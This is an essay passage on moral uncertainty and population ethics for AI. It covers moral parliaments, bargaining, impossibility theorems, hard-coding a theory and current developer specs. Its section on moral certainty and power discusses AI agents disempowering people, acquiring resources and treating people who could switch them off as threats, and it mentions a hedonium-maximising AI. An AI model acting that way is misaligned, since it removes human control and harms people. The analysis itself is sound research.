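Greaves and Ord take seriously the possibility that these results discredit expected moral value. A rule is bad if it lets a tiny credence that setting cats on fire is good govern our conduct. They also discuss Pascal's mugging, Bostrom's story of an unarmed mugger who offers any finite reward we name in exchange for our wallet. We presumably have some tiny credence that the mugger can deliver, so if we name a large enough reward, handing over the wallet has the higher expected value. Handing it over seems wrong, but that is no reason to stop insuring our homes, even though the chance of ever making a claim may be well under 1%.

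Greaves and Ord argue that the extinction and settlement results are more like insurance than like Pascal's mugging. Credence in the total and critical-level views should probably not be below 1%, and few people find it repugnant to protect humanity or settle space. The effective weak repugnant conclusion is more like the mugging, because it follows at any credence above zero and most people do find it repugnant. They think it justifies only a local repair to the rule, for tiny probabilities of enormous stakes, though they accept that some readers will reject the rule altogether. But this repair would not help with super-beneficiaries, because the rule can recommend giving them everything, and so ending humanity, to someone whose credence in the total view is far from tiny.

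In *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism*, Szabo, Such and colleagues (2023) propose a larger change for artificial agents. They imagine a firefighting robot with 99% credence in a utilitarian theory and 1% in a theory of strict duties, which assigns values hundreds or thousands of times larger. If the robot maximizes expected value, it follows the theory of strict duties. One remedy is to rank actions by the weighted median of the theories' valuations, which limits the influence of extreme values. But if one theory has more than half the credence, its valuation is always the median, so a rival with 49% has no influence.

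### A parliament of theories

Newberry and Ord develop the moral parliament, an idea Bostrom suggested in 2006. Each theory has delegates in proportion to our credence in it, and the delegates bargain before they vote. Under proportional chances voting, each option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes. Even a small minority might therefore win and impose something the majority hates, which gives the majority a reason to offer a compromise.

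Such a lottery would occasionally select an option that almost every delegate opposed. Newberry and Ord avoid this by having the delegates bargain and vote as if a lottery will decide, and then choosing the option with the most votes. Members of a real parliament would soon realize that there was no lottery, but these delegates are imaginary, so we can stipulate that they expect one.

In a moral parliament, a theory's number of delegates depends only on our credence in it, so high stakes do not give it more votes. Multiplying every value on the total view by a million would not change how its delegates rank options and lotteries. Stakes matter only within a theory, where delegates can give way on a vote that matters little to them in return for support on one that matters more. Rethink Priorities, a research organization, has built a software version of the parliament in which delegates for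 different worldviews divide money among charitable projects.

The price is inconsistency. Suppose that three theories have a third of the delegates each and rank three options as follows:

| | Theory 1 | Theory 2 | Theory 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | X | Y | Z |
| Second | Y | Z | X |
| Worst | Z | X | Y |

Suppose two thirds of the delegates prefer X to Y, two thirds prefer Y to Z, and two thirds prefer Z to X. A parliament that considers two options at a time would swap Z for Y, Y for X, and X for Z again. If each swap carried a fee, the agent would pay three times and end up where it started. Newberry and Ord call this a major defect but an almost unavoidable one, since the philosopher Nick Beckstead has shown that every rule for ordinary uncertainty is either reckless about tiny probabilities, too timid, or inconsistent in this way. According to *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems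 in AI Value Alignment* (2019), adding uncertainty to an AI's objective also raises problems that can be stated as formal theorems.

Larger decisions reduce the problem because they give delegates more to trade. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, illustrate this with a closely related model. An agent must choose whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to donate a million dollars to homeless people or to reducing extinction risk. It has equal credence in a total utilitarian theory, on which the donation matters far more, and a common-sense theory, on which the choice about killing matters far more. If the agent treats the choices separately, the theories are deadlocked on both, and under the model it should toss a coin for each. This gives a one-in-four chance that it kills someone and gives the money to homeless people,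 which is close to the worst result on both theories. If it treats the choices together, it kills nobody and funds extinction risk reduction, which is close to the best result on both.

Only treating the agent's whole life as a single decision would remove the problem entirely, and nobody could work out what a parliament would decide in that case. Partly for this reason, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively prefer a version of expected moral value.

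### Dividing resources by credence

Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, replace the parliament with a market. Each theory has a representative who owns a share of the agent's resources equal to the agent's credence in the theory. Someone deciding between a deworming programme and local soup kitchens would divide their donation in proportion to their credences, unless the representatives could find an arrangement they both preferred. Some large philanthropists already do something like this, whereas maximising expected moral value would usually mean giving everything to one cause.

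A deal between the theories' representatives helps when they would otherwise work against each other. Jane has equal credence in total utilitarianism and anti-natalism, the view that creating people is wrong. If half her money funds fertility treatment and half funds contraception, the effects cancel out, and both representatives would rather buy malaria nets. Kaczmarek and colleagues choose among possible deals using the Nash bargaining solution, which multiplies each representative's gain compared with no deal and selects the deal with the highest product. Suppose that spending everything on fertility treatment is worth 10 according to total utilitarianism and −10 according to anti-natalism, that contraception is worth the reverse, and that nets are worth 3 according to both. The product is highest, at 9, when all the money goes to nets.

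Expected moral value gives the same answer here. But if every value under total utilitarianism were ten times larger, fertility treatment would have the higher expected moral value, at 45 against 16.5 for nets. The bargain would not change, because every product would be ten times larger.

Some choices involve nothing that can be divided. For these, the representatives can hold lottery tickets in proportion to credence and bargain over what the winner will do. Kaczmarek and colleagues disagree among themselves about whether an agent should ever act on such a lottery, and offer the alternative of taking the option most likely to win. They also suggest that an agent treat all the plans it can decide on now as a single decision. Most people could decide about the killing and the donation together, but could not decide the rest of their lives at the same time. By that standard, an AI that was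 better at planning would have to decide more at once.

### One case under both rules

Shulman and Bostrom compare three policies that show how much these rules can differ. The numbers here are illustrative. Existing humans would have a total welfare of 100 if they received all the resources (policy A), 0 if digital minds received them all (B) and 90 if humans kept 0.01% (C). Digital minds with all the resources would have a total welfare of 10 million. The agent has 20% credence in the total view and 80% in a person-affecting view, and uses the content-based method to compare them.

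| Policy | Value on the total view | Value on the person-affecting view | Expected moral value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: all to humans | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| B: all to digital minds | 10,000,000 | 0 | 2,000,000 |
| C: 99.99% to digital minds | 9,999,090 | 90 | 1,999,890 |

B has the highest expected moral value. Existing humans lose 90 in moving from C to B, and this loss counts on both theories. Digital minds gain another 1,000, which counts only on the total view and so adds 200 after weighting. B beats C whenever the digital total exceeds 4.5 million.

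In a parliament of 100 delegates, 20 represent the total view and 80 represent the person-affecting view. Without a deal, the lottery would give A an 80% chance and B a 20% chance. For the person-affecting delegates, the lottery has an expected value of 80, so they prefer C, which guarantees 90. For the total view's delegates, the lottery has an expected value of about two million, so they prefer C, which is worth about ten million. Everyone therefore votes for C, but only because the delegates falsely believe that a lottery would decide the outcome. If the person-affecting delegates knew that the option with the most votes would win, they could use their 80 votes to secure A, which is worth 100 to them, and would have no reason to accept C.

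A unanimous deal on C also fails if credence in the total view is below 10%. At 5%, the person-affecting delegates expect 95 from the lottery, so they vote for A rather than accept 90 from C. The bargaining might continue, since Newberry and Ord allow delegates to introduce new options. The total view's delegates could propose a split that leaves humans with 96, or ask only some of the other delegates to vote for C.

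Expected moral value selects C only when credence in the total view is between about one in a million and 9%. In that range, the parliament rejects a unanimous deal on C. Above 9%, expected moral value selects B. If the digital total were a billion times larger, expected moral value would select B at any credence above about one in eleven billion, but the parliament's threshold would still be 10%.

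The market model leads to another result. Without a deal, each representative spends its own share, so digital minds get 20% of the resources and humans get 80%. The person-affecting representative has no reason to agree to C, because humans can reach 90 with a ten-thousandth of the resources and would do better with 80%. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt point out that bargaining between theories is only a metaphor, so there is no obvious fact about what would happen if they failed to agree. In this case, the assumption made about that determines whether humans keep most of the world's resources or almost none.

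## The case against writing one population theory into an AI

Every method of handling moral doubt gives strange results in some cases, so a developer might prefer to hard-code the most plausible population theory, making it the AI's objective with no provision for doubt or revision. The impossibility theorems show that any theory the developer chooses will violate some plausible principle. One proof is short enough to give in full.

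### Four principles and a circle

The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius has proved several impossibility theorems about populations. The simplest one in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* rests on four principles:

- Quality: some perfectly equal population with very high welfare is at least as good as any population with very low positive welfare, however large.
- Egalitarian dominance: if two populations are the same size, and everyone in the first has the same welfare and is better off than everyone in the second, the first is better.
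- Inequality aversion: for any well-off group, there is some larger, badly-off group such that putting everyone at a given level in between would be at least as good as leaving the two groups unequal.
- Dominance addition: making everyone who exists better off and adding people with lives worth living does not make things worse.

The last three columns show the value of each of the four populations on the total view, the average view and a critical-level view with a threshold of 5.

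| Population | Who is in it | Total | Average | Critical level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 people at 100 | 100,000 | 100 | 95,000 |
| A+ | 1,000 people at 101 and 1,000,000 at 1 | 1,101,000 | 1.1 | −3,904,000 |
| Z2 | 1,001,000 people at 2 | 2,002,000 | 2 | −3,003,000 |
| Z3 | 1,001,000 people at 3 | 3,003,000 | 3 | −2,002,000 |

Quality implies that A is at least as good as Z3, and egalitarian dominance implies that Z3 is better than Z2. Inequality aversion implies that Z2 is at least as good as A+, because in moving from A+ to Z2 a thousand people lose 99 each, a million gain 1 each, and everyone ends up equal. Dominance addition implies that A+ is at least as good as A. Together, these steps imply that A is better than itself, which is impossible.

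The numbers are illustrative, because quality and inequality aversion imply only that some suitable populations exist. Anyone who thinks a million people are too few to justify the levelling can add more, and the argument still works.

Each theory in the table avoids the contradiction by giving up one principle. The total view gives up quality, because it makes Z3 about thirty times as good as A. The average view and the critical-level view give up dominance addition. They rank A+ below A, although everyone in A would be better off in A+ and the newcomers have lives worth living.

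A simple person-affecting view compares any two populations by adding up the gains and losses of the people who exist in both. If the original thousand people appear in all four populations, all four steps hold under this method. The view satisfies every principle, but it ranks the populations in a circle, so a machine told to find the best one would have no answer.

### Leaving some comparisons open

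A utility function assigns a number to every outcome and therefore ranks every pair of outcomes. Peter Eckersley, who presented the theorem in this form, argues that AI systems that make high-stakes decisions about people's lives should not have a utility function. He applies this to existing software as well as superintelligence. Software that allocates doctors' time already has to trade some patients' length of life against other patients' quality of life or fertility.

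One alternative is a partial ordering, which lets the machine leave some pairs of outcomes undecided. Leaving only one principle undecided is not enough. Suppose the ordering leaves A and Z3 undecided but follows the other three principles. It then ranks Z3 above Z2, Z2 at least level with A+, and A+ at least level with A. These rankings imply that Z3 is better than A, which decides the pair. Eckersley proves that every circle of this kind requires at least two undecided principles.

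Two open comparisons can be enough. Eckersley cites the philosopher John Broome's theory that the critical level is vague as one that seems to meet the requirement. Suppose the level lies somewhere between 0 and 5, with no fact about exactly where. Z3 and A+ are both better than A if the level is 0, and both worse than A if it is 5, so those two comparisons stay open. Wherever the level lies in that range, Z3 is better than Z2, and Z2 is better than A+.

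Another option is to give the machine probabilities, such as a 70% chance that one outcome is better than another. Every complete ranking violates at least one of the four principles, so the probabilities of violating each of them must add up to at least 100%. At least one principle therefore has a 25% chance or more of being violated. For a circle with n steps, the minimum is 1/n. The highest of the four probabilities can be as low as 25% only if all four are equal, but hardly anyone doubts egalitarian dominance. If the machine assigns zero probability to violating that principle, at least one of the other three must have at least a one-in-three chance of being violated.

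Assigning probabilities to the rankings does not stop the machine from cycling either. If it gives equal credence to four rankings, each of which violates a different principle, each step has a 75% chance of being right. A machine that always chose whichever of two populations was more likely to be better would swap A for A+, A+ for Z2, Z2 for Z3 and Z3 for A, much as a moral parliament can. Eckersley suggests that a machine could take the option most likely to be best only if it leads the runner-up by some margin, and otherwise ask a person. If the machine considered all four populations at once, each would have a 25% chance of being best, and it would ask. If it considered them in pairs, one option would always lead by 50 percentage points, so it would ask only if the required margin were larger than that.

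Learning values from people does not solve the problem if the result is still a complete ranking. People who compared these populations two at a time might well approve every step, and their answers would then contain the contradiction. When someone can't say which of two outcomes is better, current methods tend to treat this as no information or as a near tie. Eckersley thinks the person may instead be torn between aims that have no common measure. Learning only from people alive today could also build in a person-affecting view, since future people can't give feedback.

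A parliament of theories has the same difficulty. If the delegates' votes produce a complete ranking, that ranking violates one of the principles. If they don't, the agent has no consistent objective to maximize.

### Moral certainty and power

Eckersley also proposes two conjectures about power, without proving them. The "totalitarian convergence conjecture" is that powerful agents that are certain of an open-ended objective, and always want more of whatever it measures, will try to disempower others in all or almost all cases. The "pluralistic non-convergence conjecture" is that powerful agents with uncertain objectives will not do this unless the others probably threaten a wide range of objectives. He reasons that other people may use their power to obstruct what an agent wants, and that an agent unsure of what is right has more reason to tolerate them. He sees the same pattern in human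 politics, where totalitarian movements have often claimed moral certainty.

The conjecture about agents that are certain fits the AI that fills the universe with hedonium, because that AI has a use for the matter in human bodies. The conjecture about uncertain agents is harder to believe. An agent unsure whether to accept the total view or the average view could use energy and computing power under either, so it has a reason to acquire them before it decides. People who can switch it off also threaten almost anything it might end up wanting, so the exception could apply to them. Uncertainty seems to protect people only if the agent thinks that they may know something it doesn't, or that they have a right to decide.

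### Accepting the repugnant conclusion

Some philosophers would draw the opposite lesson from the theorem. If the four principles cannot all be true, they think we should reject quality as the least convincing. The other three then rank the populations without contradiction, with A at the bottom and Z3 at the top. Michael Huemer and Torbjörn Tännsjö both accept the repugnant conclusion. According to *Does the Repugnant Conclusion Have Important Implications for Axiology* (Budolfson and Spears, 2022), the core of their case is that lives with low positive welfare have value and a theory of welfare should recognize it.

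Budolfson and Spears add their own argument that rejecting the total view doesn't avoid repugnant results. Philosophers usually compare two separate populations, but real choices add people to a population that already exists. Suppose a million people live at welfare −10. Adding 1,000 people at welfare 100 brings the average to −9.89, while adding a billion people at welfare 1 brings it to 0.99. On the average view, adding the billion barely worthwhile lives is therefore better. It would still be better if they came with a thousand more lives of terrible suffering. Even adding a billion lives at exactly zero would be better than adding the thousand excellent ones, though not on the total view.

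Budolfson and Spears extend the result to a large family of theories, including critical-level views. A threshold of 5 blocks this example, because each life at welfare 1 then counts as a loss regardless of who else exists. For the example to work on such a view, the lives in the larger group would have to be slightly above the threshold.

Other theories avoid the result by treating some goods as better than any amount of others. Budolfson and Spears reply that these theories have repugnant implications too. If opera is one of these superior goods, one more minute of it for one person could outweigh a lifetime of severe intestinal pain for everyone else.

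Many specialists now give the repugnant conclusion less weight as an objection. In 2021, 29 scholars, including Spears, Zuber, Greaves, Ord, MacAskill and Sebo, published a joint statement, *What should we agree on about the repugnant conclusion*. According to the abstract that Spears (2021) posted with it, "it may be time to move on".

These arguments make the total view look no worse than its rivals, but none of the theories is safe to maximize, because a machine would act on the repugnant implications of whichever theory it was given. Eckersley thinks it would be irresponsible to adopt one of the disputed implications while experts are so uncertain and there is no political consensus.

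Budolfson and Spears also argue that the choice of theory matters little for public policy, using climate change as their example. Even if fertility and mortality had moved to replacement levels overnight, the world would have about nine billion people in 2050 instead of ten billion, and emissions would be only about 10% lower. The total and average views probably both imply that emissions should fall faster than governments can achieve, and therefore that governments should cut them as fast as politics allows.

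But this agreement depends on governments having few options. A powerful AI would have many more, and the theories disagree about those. The machine with 1,000 units of resources would build five million tiny minds if it followed the total view and one enormous mind if it followed the average view.

### The cost of having no answer

An undecided agent still needs some way to proceed. Eckersley lists several options, such as doing nothing, choosing at random, asking for supervision or researching the question further, and admits that none is ideal. An AI that did nothing whenever it was undecided would keep whatever population it started with. An AI that treated indecision as permission could do worse. With Broome's vague threshold, it could drop a plan for Z3 in favour of A, since it has no view on which is better, and then drop A in favour of A+ for the same reason, even though it ranks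 A+ below Z3.

In *No Easy Eutopia*, an August 2025 essay from the research organization Forethought, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that the stakes are enormous. They measure the value of a future by comparing it with gambles. A future has less than half the value of the best feasible one if a coin toss between that best future and extinction would be better. They imagine a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion happy people who are free to live almost as they like, and argue that even this could miss most of the value that was possible.

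Population ethics is one of their main reasons. On the total view, a civilization that stays in the Milky Way gives up nearly all the value it could create, because we could affect about 20 billion galaxies. On a critical-level view, a future full of happy but very short-lived digital minds might be worse than nothing. People could lose most of the value by being indifferent to the question, even if they never adopt a wrong theory. Several other things also have to go right besides population size. If the value of the future is the product of five independent factors, each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the factors average 0.5 but the expected value of the future is only about 0.03.

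The argument relies heavily on measuring value by gambles. Most people would choose the common-sense utopia over a coin toss that might end humanity, and MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that their view is not intuitively obvious. Someone who trusts this preference can deny that the utopia loses most of the possible value.

Even if MacAskill and Moorhouse are right, it doesn't follow that we should hard-code a theory. They emphasize that often no choice turns out well on most reasonable moral views. They also warn that the first settlers of space could capture almost all the resources that will ever be available, so mistakes made then might last. If an AI with a hard-coded theory did the settling, any error in the theory could become permanent.

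Whether to hard-code a theory now depends on the chance of choosing correctly now, the chance of doing so later, and the value lost by waiting. Suppose that acting on the right theory secures all the achievable value and acting on a wrong one secures none. If developers have a 40% chance of choosing correctly now, hard-coding has an expected value of 0.4. Suppose that keeping the AI correctable would give people a 50% chance of later finding the right theory and acting on it, but the delay would waste 5% of the value. Waiting then has an expected value of 0.475, so hard-coding would be better only if today's choice had more than a 47.5% chance of being right. Waiting may not help, though. Forethought's essay warns that society might keep its present values without improving them, or that its values might drift into worthlessness.

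### Fair principles instead of true ones

Developers might not need to know which theory is true. In 2020 the philosopher Iason Gabriel proposed that they look for fair principles that people could endorse despite their moral disagreements. Developers might find such principles by looking for overlap between moral traditions, by asking what people would choose if they didn't know their own place in society, or by holding a vote.

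Fair procedures are hard to apply to population ethics, because we have to decide who takes part before we can call a procedure fair. People who know that they will exist, but not who they will be, have reason to want high average welfare. If they might not exist at all, they also have reason to want a larger population. A vote among living people excludes everyone whose existence is in question. Fair procedures may work better for narrower questions, such as who can authorize the creation of a trillion digital minds and how later generations could reverse that decision.

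### What developers do now

Today's AI models acquire their values through training, not from a written formula. On its *Alignment* page, Anthropic describes developing methods, environments and datasets to train its model Claude to be helpful, harmless and honest. Developers also publish documents describing the behaviour they want, and in October 2026 OpenAI reorganized its version, the Model Spec, around five values. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarizes them: models should serve what people intend, limit harm, be truthful about what they know and do, help people choose for themselves, and work with care. None of these is a rule for comparing populations. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need judgment for situations their instructions don't cover, but should remain faithful to human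 intent and oversight.

The Model Spec warns that a model undermines human agency if it privately decides "what future society should choose" (quoted by Mowshowitz, 2026, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*). The model may point out consequences that people have overlooked and help them reflect, but it should not treat its prediction of what they will decide as a decision they have made. It should also support human attempts to correct it or shut it down.

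A model that followed this guidance while planning a space settlement would presumably explain where the population theories disagree and let people choose. That resembles Eckersley's suggestion that an undecided machine ask for supervision. This approach doesn't settle who should choose, and those people might pick a theory as rigid as any a programmer could have written into the model.

Mowshowitz contrasts the Model Spec's rules of action with Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which emphasizes character and virtue. Neither kind of document guarantees that a model will behave as described. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that Anthropic's efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Decisions about trillions of digital minds are very unlike the everyday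 requests models handle now. Poor generalization would also be a problem for a developer who tried to train a model to follow the total view, because the model might add up welfare correctly in every training example but act quite differently when deciding how to use a galaxy.
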